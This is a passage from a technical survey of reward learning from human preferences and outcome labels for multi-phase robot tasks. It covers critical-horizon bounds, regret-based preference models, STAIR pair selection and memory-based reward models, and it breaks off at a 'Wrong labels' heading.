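Suppose $\mu$ makes the right move in each phase of the cup task half the time, and a wrong move ends the run. Under reward A, which gives 3 points for placing the cup and none for anything else, the average return is 0.375 at the start, 0.75 after reaching the cup and 1.5 after grasping it. The right move therefore has an advantage of 0.375 in the first phase, 0.75 in the second and 1.5 in the third, so advantages give the robot feedback in every phase even though reward A comes only at the end.

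In Theorem 6, Jia and colleagues show that maximising accurately estimated advantages of a policy $\mu$ leads to a near-optimal policy, given good coverage. Over a run, the advantages add up on average to the new policy's return minus $\mu$'s return, and $\mu$'s return is constant. In principle any $\mu$ works, but the values of the advantages depend on $\mu$, so you can't tell from them how much partial credit a rater would give.

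The method fails if the reward is the Q-function, which is the average return after an action, without subtracting the return from following $\mu$. A robot that waits with the cup in its gripper keeps an average return of 1.5, so it receives a reward of 1.5 for every step of waiting. It therefore collects more reward by waiting for ten steps before placing the cup than by placing it immediately. Waiting has an advantage of zero, so using the advantage as the reward doesn't encourage this. Theorem 7 gives a task in which maximising the Q-function loses at least a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 1.

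### Signals that fade

Emadi (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic result in *The Critical Horizon*, a preprint about factory inspection and reasoning by language models. An item goes through a series of stages, and an inspector then passes or fails it. Emadi asks how many of these verdicts are needed to tell whether one particular stage worked properly.

A fault changes the mix of states that the stage produces. The signal, $\Delta^2$, measures the size of this change as the chi-squared divergence between the mixes with and without the fault. At most a fraction $\eta$ of the signal survives each later stage. Emadi calls $\eta$ the contraction coefficient.

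For example, suppose a grip is either firm or loose and has a 10% chance of switching at each later step. If one robot starts with a firm grip and another with a loose one, their chances of having a firm grip differ by 100 percentage points at first, by 80 after one step and by 64 after two. The signal depends on the square of this difference, so $\eta$ is 0.64. After ten steps, the difference is 11 points and about 1% of the signal remains.

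For a stage that is $d$ steps before the verdict, the signal in the verdict is at most $\eta^d\Delta^2$. Telling a good stage from a faulty one with a total error rate of $\epsilon$ then takes at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{d}\,\Delta^2}$$

verdicts. Ignoring the factor for the error rate and solving for $d$ gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance at which $n$ verdicts could be enough:

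$$d_{\text{crit}}\approx\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

Emadi's example is a semiconductor process with 50 stages, a signal of 0.2 and 10,000 test wafers. With a contraction coefficient of 0.85, the critical horizon is ln 2,000 / ln(1/0.85) = 7.60 / 0.163, or about 47 stages, so the first few stages lie beyond it. With a coefficient of 0.90, the horizon is about 72 stages, which covers the whole process. The table uses the same simplified formula to give the minimum number of verdicts at different distances.

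| Steps before the verdict | Contraction 0.85 | Contraction 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 290 | 70 |
| 50 | 17,000 | 970 |
| 100 | 57 million | 190,000 |

Final testing may still be practical somewhat beyond the critical horizon. At 50 stages and a coefficient of 0.85, the engineer has 10,000 wafers and needs at least 17,000, but might be able to test more. At 100 stages, testing enough extra wafers is no longer an option. Emadi concludes that final testing is sufficient when the coefficient is 0.90, but because the general bound gives only a minimum, it shows only that 10,000 wafers might be enough. The preprint proves a matching upper limit for a simplified test between two known success rates.

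Emadi checked the formulas on simulated chains of ten states. The measured signal matched the predicted decay exactly, as expected, because the chains were built to make the bound hold with equality. In a more informative test, with 1,000 samples for each hypothesis and a coefficient of 0.7, accuracy in judging a step fell from 89% at a distance of one step to chance at about 23 steps, slightly before the predicted 26. The preprint's experiments with language models, on school mathematics problems, tested other claims. The predicted rate of decay is still untested in real reasoning and in people's comparisons.

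Intermediate checks greatly reduce the number of samples needed because the signal only has to last until the next check. One check halfway through the 50 stages cuts the minimum for the first stage from 17,000 samples to about 290. If every stage blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced checks minimise the worst case. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checks, even spacing gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for the other layouts. If some stages blur the signal more than others, the engineer should place each check as late as the sample budget allows, which puts more checks where the signal fades fastest. The number of checks must grow almost in proportion to the length of the process to keep the number of samples from growing exponentially.

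### How both results can hold

Emadi attributes the conflict with Jia and colleagues to coverage, because $C$ grows exponentially with length in deep processes where any step may fail. This is right for tasks in which a single mistake is fatal. Suppose the dataset's policy gets each step right 90% of the time. After 50 steps, only 0.5% of its runs are still on track, compared with all of a perfect policy's runs, so $C$ is 194. If the dataset's policy gets each step right only half the time, $C$ is about $10^{15}$, and the favourable bound gives no useful guarantee.

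However, the signal can fade even when coverage is good. In the grip example, firm and loose grips both stay common throughout, so $C$ doesn't grow with the length of the run, yet the signal is almost gone after ten steps. The two results are compatible here because Jia and colleagues bound the error in a policy's average return, while Emadi asks whether a particular step was good. A step that is very hard to judge from the verdict also has very little effect on it. In the semiconductor example, a fault 50 stages from the end changes the chance of passing by at most about half a percentage point, so an engineer who cares only about the pass rate loses little by misjudging that stage.

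This holds as long as the later steps keep weakening the early grasp's effect on the outcome. A more careful policy might maintain a firm grip through those steps, which would make the early grasp matter a lot. Predicting that policy's success from the old data again depends on coverage, meaning whether the data include enough examples of similar behavior.

Emadi's bound also counts only information from the verdicts. The learner in the preprint can see every intermediate state, but the statistical tests behind the bound don't use those states. In the grip example, an engineer could learn from a few labelled runs that a firm grip at the end counts as success. Unlabelled recordings would then show how often each grip turns into the other, and the engineer could multiply these rates to get the small effect of an early grasp. This works only if the recordings show the relevant states and there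 are few enough states for each to recur often.

Measuring coverage by single steps helps less with text. When a language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the state is everything written so far, so a state recurs only if all the text so far does. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering single steps then amounts to covering whole runs. A policy that is 10% more likely than another to choose each token of a particular 100-token answer produces that answer about 14,000 times as often. The same problem arises for a robot if the reward model's state has to include the full history of the run. A short summary of that history, such as the number of phases completed, would keep far more of the benefit.

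### An exponential gap in two steps

Outcomes can provide too little information even in short tasks. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove that there can be an exponential gap in a task with just two steps. Their agent learns online, meaning it collects its own data as it goes.

The agent picks a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, where one hidden direction is the target. The first step's reward rises as the choice gets closer to the target, and the second step's reward falls by the same amount, so the total is 2/3 for every choice except the target, which earns an extra 1/9. An agent that sees both rewards can tell after each attempt whether it is getting closer, and the number of attempts it needs grows roughly with $d^2$. If it sees only the total, it can't tell whether it is getting closer until it happens to choose the target.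 The number of possible directions grows exponentially with $d$, and in 100 dimensions the construction allows about 640 million.

This theorem is about numerical outcome rewards, but the idea also applies to comparisons if raters choose by total return. Two runs that both miss the target have equal totals, so a rater would choose between them at random.

Chen and colleagues prove that when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially with the length of the run and the accuracy required. It also grows in proportion to the task's coverability, which is the best coverage ratio that any data distribution could achieve for all policies at once. In the hidden-target task, every direction leads to a different state, so the coverability is as large as the number of directions. With labels on each step, a learner can avoid this problem by using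 the simple shape of the rewards, which it can't do with labels on the total.

An agent may fail to achieve good coverage even when it is possible. Suppose the first step is worth 0.20, and at the second step the agent chooses between action X, worth 0.20, and action Y, worth 0.19. A mistaken reward model gives 0 for the first step, 0.38 for X and 0.39 for Y. If the agent has only tried Y, both sets of rewards give the correct total of 0.39. An agent trained on the mistaken model keeps choosing Y, so it never collects a run with X, which would expose the error. Chen and colleagues prove that a method which first fits a reward and then plans with it can stay stuck like this forever. Their own algorithm chooses the reward and the plan together and favours combinations with a high predicted return, which leads the agent to try X. An agent that sometimes acts at random would also try X eventually.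 In the cup task, this is a reason to show raters unusual runs as well as the current policy's best ones.

### What the rater looks at

Whether Emadi's limit applies to human comparisons depends on how the raters judge. If they look only at whether each robot put the cup on the shelf, each answer depends on two outcomes, so 10,000 comparisons carry no more information than 20,000 outcome labels. In the 50-stage example, this would extend the critical horizon from 47 stages to 51 at best. The real gain would probably be smaller, because many pairs have equal outcomes. If 10% of runs succeed, only 18% of random pairs contain one success and one failure.

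If the raters watch the whole run and weigh the steps, the bound doesn't apply directly. A rater who sees a loose grip can mark it down, so the information reaches the label without passing through the later steps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two runs are otherwise equal, a grasp worth 1 point in one of them raises the chance of a rater preferring that run from 50% to 73%, wherever in the run it happens. Differences in the other steps add noise. If they typically total 10 points, the same grasp raises the average chance only to about 54%. If the differences at each step are independent, this noise grows slowly, and the number of comparisons needed to detect the grasp grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run.

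Most raters probably fall between these extremes. Someone watching a three-minute video may miss an early loose grip, or forgive it because the cup ended up on the shelf. Before paying for a large dataset, engineers can check whether raters notice such differences by giving several of them the same pairs of runs with equal outcomes. If the raters agree no more often than chance, their comparisons probably add little information beyond the outcomes, and the engineers should plan for shorter clips or intermediate checks. If they agree more often than that, a second set of pairs that differ only in the first phase would show whether early events affect their choices.

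## Interpreting people's choices and selecting pairs

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a rater adds up the reward in each clip and tends to prefer the larger total. Raters may instead care about where a clip leaves the robot, or how well the robot used its starting position. A reward model trained on the wrong assumption about how raters choose can overvalue some phases, even with unlimited data.

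### Three readings of a choice

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) compares several accounts of how people choose between clips. Each account gives every clip a score and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between two clips' scores. The scores use the value of a state, $V^*(s)$, the average return the best policy would collect from that state onwards. A clip starts in state $s_0$, ends in state $s_L$ and has a total reward of $R$.

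- **Partial return** is $R$ alone, as in the usual formula.
- **Reward plus end value** is $R+V^*(s_L)$. It credits the clip with what the robot could still achieve from where the clip stops.
- **Regret** is $V^*(s_0)-[R+V^*(s_L)]$. It measures how much return the robot gave up compared with the best behaviour from the same start. Raters prefer the clip with less regret.

To compare them on the cup task, suppose that placing the cup adds 3 to the reward and ends the run, every step subtracts 0.1, and there is no discounting. Under the best policy, which takes ten steps for each phase, the value is 0 at the start, 1 beside the cup and 2 with the cup in the gripper. The table lists the scores for five clips of ten steps each.

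| Clip | Partial return | Reward plus end value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the start | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Reaches the cup | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grasps the cup | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Holds the cup without moving on | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Places the cup | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose a rater compares the robot that reaches the cup with the one that just holds it. A rater who judges by partial return picks each robot half the time. A rater who counts the end value picks the holding robot 73% of the time, because it is closer to finishing. A rater who judges by regret picks the reaching robot 73% of the time, because the holding robot wasted ten steps. Regret is zero for any clip in which the robot acts optimally, so this rater has no general preference for later phases.

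When a task involves no randomness, different interpretations predict the same choice for some pairs. If both clips start in the same state, the starting value cancels out, so regret and reward plus end value predict the same choice. If both clips also run to the end of the task, their end values are zero, so partial return predicts that choice too. Comparisons of whole runs from the same starting state meet both conditions.

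When luck affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues adjust regret to measure the quality of the decision. The regret of a step is then the negative of its advantage under the best policy. If trying to place the cup is the best decision, the attempt has zero regret even if the robot knocks the cup away.

This adjustment makes regret-based choices very informative. Knox and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that error-free choices by regret, over all pairs of clips of a given length, determine which policies are best. Error-free choices by partial return can fail to do so, as with the careful and bold policies earlier. But the theorem relies on demanding assumptions about the raters, who must know the best action in every state and prefer a good gamble that failed to a bad one that paid off. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by decisions or by outcomes, and that training and interface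 design influence which they use.

### What people chose in a delivery game

To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The participants judged clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either event ended the run. Other moves cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin earned $1, and a roadblock cost an extra $1. The participants learned these amounts by driving the van on practice maps and then on the real one.

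Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, answering left, right, same or can't tell. The team discarded the data from 58 people who did badly on a comprehension quiz and from 35 others who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 choices by 50 people.

Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. On choices held back from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to assigning the person's actual answer a probability of roughly 56%, 54% and 50%, so most of the variation in people's answers remained unexplained. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, did not change the fit.

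Knox and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula, with separate weights for the reward in the clip, the end value and the starting value, which reduced the loss to 0.55. With the weight on reward scaled to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 on the end value and −0.53 on the starting value. The weight on the starting value would be −1 for pure regret and 0 for reward plus end value. The participants therefore counted almost all of the end value but subtracted only about half of the starting value.

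A rater with these weights would score the five cup clips at −1.00 for waiting, −0.06 for reaching, 0.35 for grasping, −0.18 for holding and 0.94 for placing. Among the clips in which the robot works efficiently, later ones still score higher. Holding the cup idly scores only slightly below reaching for it efficiently.

The study is a limited guide to how people rate robot videos, because its clips were only three moves long and its participants knew the exact reward for every event. It also deliberately included many pairs on which regret and partial return disagree. This is a good way to tell the two apart, but it doesn't show how often they disagree in an ordinary dataset.

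Longer clips may add a memory bias. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds in one trial. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial. Watching a robot is very different from being in pain, so the rule may not carry over. If it does, people rating a three-minute run would give too much weight to the last few seconds, in addition to any credit they give for the robot's final position.

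### How a preference for late clips can reward lingering

Suppose the raters choose by reward plus end value, but the engineers fit the usual model, which adds up step rewards. Dividing each score in the table by ten gives step rewards that reproduce the raters' choices between the five clips: −0.1 for waiting, 0 for reaching, 0.1 for grasping, 0.1 for holding and 0.2 for placing.

A robot that finishes promptly collects a total reward of 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If the time limit is 100 steps, a robot that reaches the cup, grasps it and then holds it until time runs out collects 0 + 1 + 8 = 9. The raters favoured the holding clip because a robot with the cup in its gripper has a good chance of finishing the task. The fitted model counts that chance of later success as reward and adds it again at every step.

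Comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine the constant added to each step's reward, so a different constant could remove the problem. Christiano and colleagues' convention of rescaling rewards to a mean of zero doesn't remove it here. If the five clips are equally common, this subtracts 0.06 from each step's reward, and holding until the time limit still earns more (3) than finishing promptly (1.2).

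Raters who choose by regret cause fewer problems. Their choices fit step rewards of −0.1 for waiting and holding and 0 for everything else. Rescaling adds 0.04 to each step, so finishing promptly earns 1.2 and holding until the time limit earns −4. With the weights from the delivery game, holding would also lose reward after rescaling, but only about 0.02 per step.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examined this mix-up in general in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If raters choose by regret and engineers fit summed reward, the fitted function approximates each action's advantage relative to the best policy. Using the exact advantage as a reward does no harm, because in every state the best action scores 0 and all others score less. The highest possible return is therefore 0, and only the best policies achieve it. This holds at any discount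 rate, so changing the rate doesn't cause the problem it does with whole-run comparisons.

The exact advantage is also a form of potential shaping, with the value of each state as its potential. In the cup task, a good reaching step has a reward of −0.1 but raises the value by 0.1, so it scores 0, while a wasted step scores −0.1. In simulations, this immediate feedback helped agents learn faster from a fitted advantage than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the usual formula works so well in practice even though it describes people's choices poorly.

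However, a fitted advantage contains errors, and even small ones can change whether the robot finishes. A loop is any behaviour that returns the robot to the state it started from, such as holding still. If some loop has a positive total under the fitted reward, a robot with no time limit or discounting can repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the robot will always end the run, even in tasks where it should keep going.

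Knox and colleagues tested this rule about loops on 1,080 reward models trained on choices that a program generated by regret, in small grid tasks. They compared agents that maximised the fitted reward over time with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently for only 75 of the models, and the rule correctly predicted which would do better for 73 of them. The problem doesn't affect agents that take the highest-scoring action, because adding a constant to the score of every action in a state doesn't change which scores highest, but this method is right only if raters choose by regret.

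A more general remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the task and fix the reward at zero for every step after the end, which gives the scale a zero point. In the 2023 experiments, this moved the best action's score in each state closer to zero, though not all the way.

Knox and colleagues tested this remedy on the human data from the delivery game, using a scale where 1 is the best possible policy and 0 is acting at random. Without clips that continued past the end, the partial-return model scored −12.7 and the regret model scored 0.999. With those clips, both models came close to the best policy when they learned from about 180 or more choices. With smaller samples, the regret model did so more often than the partial-return model.

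Fitting regret directly, as those results might suggest, is harder because the value of each state depends on the best policy for the learned reward, which changes throughout training. Knox and colleagues approximated these values using a set of policies computed in advance and a reward with only six features, and training was still slower and less stable. Wrongly assuming that raters choose by regret also seems to do more harm than wrongly assuming that they choose by partial return. In simulations, fitting partial return to choices made by regret worked better than fitting regret to choices made by partial return.

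The distinction also matters for chatbots. In the systems that Knox and colleagues discuss, raters compare single replies, and training maximises the score of each reply as though the conversation ended there. This ignores everything that follows if the score is a reward. But if raters already judge a reply by how well it serves the rest of the conversation, the score is closer to an advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. For example, a clarifying question achieves little by itself but may be the best first reply in a long task.

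### Choosing pairs from the same phase

Engineers can also change which clips they ask raters to compare. Luan and colleagues designed STAIR to favour pairs of clips from similar points in the task, reasoning that comparing a robot approaching a window with one sliding it open gives little information about how to do either well.

Luan and colleagues give two somewhat conflicting reasons for this. One is that such comparisons are confusing. They cite event segmentation theory, which Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues set out in 2007. In this theory from cognitive science, people divide continuous activity into separate events. Luan and colleagues infer that comparing clips from different events takes more mental effort and gives less reliable answers, but they don't measure effort or reliability.

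The other reason is that the answers are too predictable. In the test where people preferred later clips of a robot opening a window, the clips lasted about a second and came from expert runs. The raters were the authors, who gave 20 judgements per task and could also call two clips indistinguishable. Their clear preference for later clips suggests they didn't find these comparisons very confusing. But if the later clip nearly always wins, the answer shows only which phase is later.

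The test is also evidence about how people judge clips. If they judged by regret alone, they would show little preference for later clips, because an expert makes few mistakes in any phase. They would strongly prefer later clips if they judged by reward plus end value, or by the mixed weights from the delivery game. The question may also have led raters to favor later clips, since it asked which clip did more to achieve the goal.

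#### The theoretical case

Luan and colleagues support their method with two propositions about an idealised task, a chain of $N$ phases with $M$ possible actions in each. Each phase lasts one step, and the next phase follows whichever action the robot takes. The raters never make mistakes, and the learner stores a separate score for every action in every phase.

According to Proposition 2, a learner that draws pairs from the whole task needs, in the worst case, on the order of $NM\log(NM)$ more comparisons than one that draws pairs from within phases. The argument treats learning as sorting, and sorting $n$ items takes at least $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons. With three phases of five actions, sorting each phase separately takes 21 comparisons, while sorting all 15 actions together takes at least 41.

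However, the robot needs only the right order within each phase, not the full list, and the proof appears to undercount the lists that have this order. With two phases of two actions each, 6 of the 24 possible lists have both phases in the right order, but the proof's formula gives 2. Using 6, the minimum is $\log_2(24/6)=2$ comparisons, the same as for sorting each phase separately, so the counting argument doesn't establish the claimed gap.

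Proposition 3 uses the division of reward into a phase part and an action part, and assumes that the phase part is large enough to settle every comparison between phases. Those comparisons therefore don't show which action is better within a phase. If the learner draws pairs at random, only about one in $N$ comes from a single phase, so it needs about $N$ times as many comparisons, an excess on the order of $N^2M\log M$. With three phases of five actions, the 21 comparisons become about 70.

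Real raters are less extreme, as Luan and colleagues acknowledge. Many methods also don't draw pairs at random. A method that selects pairs on which its reward models disagree should stop selecting pairs that compare opening the window with approaching it once the models agree on which is better.

#### How STAIR finds similar clips

STAIR needs no list of phases. It estimates how hard it is for the current policy to get from one state to another, using a quantity called temporal distance:

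$$d(x,y)=\ln\frac{p(y\mid y)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ measures how often the policy visits state $y$ after starting from $x$, with later visits counting less. If the policy always gets from $x$ to $y$ in $k$ steps, the distance is $k\ln(1/\gamma)$, which is 0.10 for ten steps at a discount rate of 0.99. If only half the attempts get there, the distance rises by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A difficult grasp can therefore put a large distance between two states that are only a few steps apart, so the difficult parts of a task act as boundaries between phases.

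A neural network learns these distances from the agent's own runs by distinguishing between pairs of states from the same run and pairs from different runs. This method, called contrastive learning, uses no human labels. For two clips, STAIR averages four distances, from the start and end of one clip to the start and end of the other. The average is small if the clips cover similar parts of the task and neither spans much of it.

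STAIR then scores each candidate pair and sends the highest-scoring pairs to the rater:

$$I=(c_{\text{stage}}-d_{\text{stage}})(c_{\text{state}}+d_{\text{state}})$$

The term $d_{\text{stage}}$ is the distance between the clips, and $d_{\text{state}}$ is the disagreement among three reward models about which clip the rater will prefer. Both run from 0 to 1. In the main experiments, $c_{\text{stage}}$ was 2 and $c_{\text{state}}$ was 0.1.

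With these settings, similarity can at most double a pair's score, while disagreement can multiply it by 11. For example, a pair with a distance of 0.1 and a disagreement of 0.5 scores 1.9 × 0.6 = 1.14. A pair with a distance of 0.9 and a disagreement of 1 scores 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, so STAIR would choose the more distant pair.

The boundaries also move as the agent learns. While the robot usually fumbles the grasp, the states before and after it are far apart. Once the grasp is reliable, those states move closer together, and STAIR becomes more likely to pair a clip from before the grasp with one from after it. Luan and colleagues consider this adaptation useful, and performance fell when they updated the distances less often. But the distances therefore reflect what is difficult for the current policy, which may not match the phases a person would name.

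#### Results

The main comparison is with PEBBLE, an earlier method that here selected pairs by disagreement alone. The table gives success rates, averaged over five training attempts, on a simulated door-opening task with a robot arm.

| Comparisons | STAIR | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

STAIR also did better than PEBBLE and four other methods on the remaining multi-phase tasks. On walking and running tasks, which have no obvious phases, it beat PEBBLE and was competitive with the others.

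The averages are uncertain, with standard deviations at 500 comparisons of 23 percentage points for STAIR and 18 for PEBBLE. In a separate test where 10% of the labels were wrong, PEBBLE opened the door 91% of the time, compared with 86% with perfect labels, a difference presumably due to chance. On a harder task, sweeping a block into a hole, wrong labels lowered STAIR's success rate from 91% to 49%, which was still higher than PEBBLE's 30% with the same rate of errors.

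A scripted teacher, rather than a person, labelled every comparison in these benchmarks. This program had access to the true reward and always picked the clip with the higher total (its partial return), so comparing different phases could not cause errors in the labels. The gains must therefore come from choosing more informative pairs. No one has yet tested whether people also answer such pairs more reliably.

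In a second small study, the authors again acted as the raters. They looked at 50 pairs per task, without knowing which method had chosen them, and decided whether both clips showed the same phase. They said yes more often for STAIR's pairs than for PEBBLE's. Each clip lasted about two seconds, or 50 steps. Since an expert finishes these tasks in about 100 steps, many of the clips probably cover more than one phase.

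STAIR gets its information about phases from unlabelled runs and uses it only to choose the comparisons, and its reward model is memoryless. STAIR therefore doesn't show that a reward model can learn phases from comparisons.

### What same-phase pairs leave out

Taken to its limit, comparing only equal-length clips from the same phase would leave more than one constant undetermined. Each phase $i$ could have its own constant, $c_i$, added to every step:

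$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+c_i \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ in phase } i$$

Both clips in a pair would gain the same amount, so no number of these comparisons would reveal any of the constants.

The constants can completely change what the robot does. Adding 10 to the reward for every grasping step changes no comparison within the grasping phase, but a robot that stays there for 20 extra steps collects 200 extra points. Giving every run the same number of steps would remove the problem if the whole task had a single constant, but with a separate constant for each phase, the robot can still spend more of its time in whichever phase gives the most reward per step.

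In the idealised task of Luan and colleagues, the constants don't affect which actions are best. Each phase lasts exactly one step, so every run collects each constant once, whatever the robot does. The robot only has to pick the best action in each phase, and same-phase comparisons reveal which one that is. A real robot decides how long to stay in a phase, and its actions affect whether it reaches the next one, so the constants can change which actions are best.

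STAIR avoids the extreme case because it favours similar pairs without requiring them. Some of its pairs still come from different phases, and clips that cross a phase boundary also link the constants of the two phases. If the model gave each grasping step an extra 10 points, it would predict that raters almost always prefer a ten-step grasping clip to a ten-step placing clip. If raters often chose the placing clip, their choices would soon show that the prediction was wrong.

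Comparisons between clips from different phases would be less likely to expose an inflated reward for the later phase. If raters nearly always prefer a placing clip to a reaching clip, their answers show that placing steps should score higher, but put almost no upper limit on the gap. An extra 10 points per placing step would fit those answers very well, and it would reward the robot for hovering over the shelf.

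A better check is to compare a robot that lingers with one that moves on from the same state. Suppose both start with the cup in the gripper. In one pair of ten-step clips, one robot places the cup and the other holds it. In a second pair, of 20-step clips, one robot places the cup in the first ten steps and its clip continues past the end of the run, while the other holds the cup throughout. Under either regret or reward plus end value, a rater should pick the placing robot 73% of the time in the shorter pair and 88% in the longer one.

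Let $P$ be the total fitted reward for placing the cup and $h$ the reward for each step of holding it, with steps after the end fixed at zero. The log-odds of these choices give $P-10h=1$ and $P-20h=2$, so $h=-0.1$. If the rater instead chose by partial return, the right-hand sides would be 3 and 4, and $h$ would still be −0.1. The two pairs therefore recover the penalty for lingering in both cases, as long as the rater treats the time after the end as worth nothing. Knox and colleagues warn that people may value that time, since a robot that finishes early could do something else.

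## Giving the reward model memory of earlier phases

Choosing better pairs of clips doesn't help if the reward model can't express the difference between two phases. If the state doesn't record an earlier event, a memoryless reward can't depend on it.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) introduces a task with this problem. An agent moves around a square that contains a key zone and a treasure zone. It earns 1 point for each step in the treasure zone, but only after visiting the key zone. The state records only the agent's position, so a memoryless reward must give an agent in the treasure zone the same score whether or not it has visited the key zone.

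Even perfect data can't fix this. Suppose an agent that reaches the treasure stays there for three steps, and a rater compares four kinds of run. A memoryless model gives a total reward of $k$ for the visit to the key zone, a total of $t$ for the three steps at the treasure, and 0 elsewhere.

| Run | True return | Memoryless return |
|---|---|---|
| Visits neither zone | 0 | 0 |
| Visits only the key | 0 | $k$ |
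| Visits only the treasure | 0 | $t$ |
| Visits the key, then the treasure | 3 | $k+t$ |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater prefers the last run to the treasure-only run 95% of the time, which requires $k=3$. The rater has no preference between the key-only run and the run that visits neither zone, which requires $k=0$. Training on only these two pairs, equally often, gives a $k$ of about 1, so the reward model predicts 73% for both. It also can't represent order, so a run that visits the treasure before the key gets the same total as the successful run, even though the out-of-order run earns nothing.

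An agent trained on this reward would go to whichever zone gives more reward per step and stay there. If that is the treasure zone, the agent has no reason to fetch the key first. The theorems about recovering a reward from clips of every length don't apply here, because they assume the true reward is memoryless.

### Adding the phase to the state, or inferring it

The simplest fix is to add the missing fact to the state. If the state includes a number that is 1 when the agent has the key and 0 otherwise, the reward is memoryless again and the earlier results apply. Engineers can do this when they know the phases and have a sensor or a rule that detects them.

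Some phases are hard to define in advance. Early and colleagues give the example of a gymnastics routine, where a judge can tell when one manoeuvre has ended and the next has begun, but nobody can easily write down the conditions. In such cases the reward model can try to infer the phase from the history of the run. Early and colleagues write the return of a run as

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

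Here $h$ is a hidden state that summarises the run so far, and $\delta$ is the rule that updates it after each step. In the Key task, $h$ starts at 0, changes to 1 when the agent enters the key zone, and stays at 1. The reward for a step in the treasure zone equals $h$. Training has to find the starting value of $h$, the update rule and the reward function at the same time.

The formula covers only hidden states that affect nothing but the reward. If the key also opened a door, the agent's position would no longer be enough to predict what happens next. A cup in the gripper affects what a robot can do, so the state should probably include the gripper's contents anyway.

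### Learning the hidden state from numerical labels

Early and colleagues tested whether a model can learn such a hidden state, using runs that a program labelled with their exact returns instead of human comparisons. They trained the model to minimise the squared error in its predicted return. These labels contain far more information than a choice between two runs. Early and colleagues leave comparisons to future work.

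They used five tasks, each of which requires the model to remember something different.

| Task | What earns reward | What the model must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Being at the treasure, which costs 1 point per step until step 50 and earns 1 afterwards | The time |
| Moving | Staying inside a treasure zone that slides left and right | The zone's position and direction |
| Key | Being at the treasure after visiting the key zone | Whether the agent has the key |
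| Charger | Being at the treasure, which pays more the longer the agent has charged | The charge so far |
| Lunar Lander | Spending 50 steps on a landing pad, then taking off and hovering | The number of steps on the pad |

The memoryless model scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The other three models use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network whose memory is a set of numbers that it updates after every step. The researchers limited this memory to two numbers because they knew two would be enough for each task.

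The basic LSTM design reads the whole run and predicts only the total reward. The researchers calculate the reward for one step by subtracting the total predicted before the step from the total predicted after it. A modified design predicts a reward at every step and adds these up, so training adjusts the step rewards directly. The third design also has a skip connection, which feeds the current step straight into the part of the network that outputs the reward, so the memory can store only the past.

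For the Key task, they collected 5,000 runs of 100 random moves. They discarded some so that at most a quarter lacked the key and at most a quarter had the key but never reached the treasure. The table shows the mean squared errors on test runs.

| Model | Error in return | Error in step reward |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Basic LSTM | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| LSTM with step rewards | 0.49 | 0.002 |
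| LSTM with step rewards and skip connection | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The memoryless model predicted a run's return with a root-mean-square error of about 2.8 points, compared with about 0.6 for the skip-connection model. The skip-connection model performed best on average across the tasks.

The basic LSTM predicted returns slightly better than the other models on the Key task, but its step rewards were almost as inaccurate as the memoryless model's. An engineer working with real raters would have no true step rewards for comparison, so they would see only the good fit to whole runs.

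#### Landing and hovering

Lunar Lander has the clearest phases. Once the lander has spent 50 steps on the pad, it earns no more reward for staying there and has to take off and hover in a target zone above. The researchers trained agents on each learned reward and let them observe the learned hidden state.

Agents trained with any of the LSTM designs learned to land, but only those trained with the skip-connection model reliably learned to hover. The others almost never earned any hovering reward. The skip-connection agents even did better than agents with access to the true reward and the true hidden state. The paper suggests that the learned hidden state was easier to use, and that some errors in the learned reward may have helped by guiding the agent towards the hovering phase.

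This success depended partly on selecting the better models. About half of the LSTM models got stuck early in training, with many negative step rewards, and the researchers focused their evaluation on the best five of the ten models of each design. They ranked the models by their error in step rewards, which requires knowing the true rewards. However, most of the stuck models also had clearly larger errors in return, so an engineer could have found many of them from the return labels alone.

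The experiments also show that the agent, like the reward model, needs memory. Agents that received the true reward but couldn't observe the hidden state did poorly. An agent that can't tell whether it has the key can't reliably choose between fetching it and going to the treasure.

#### Wrong labels

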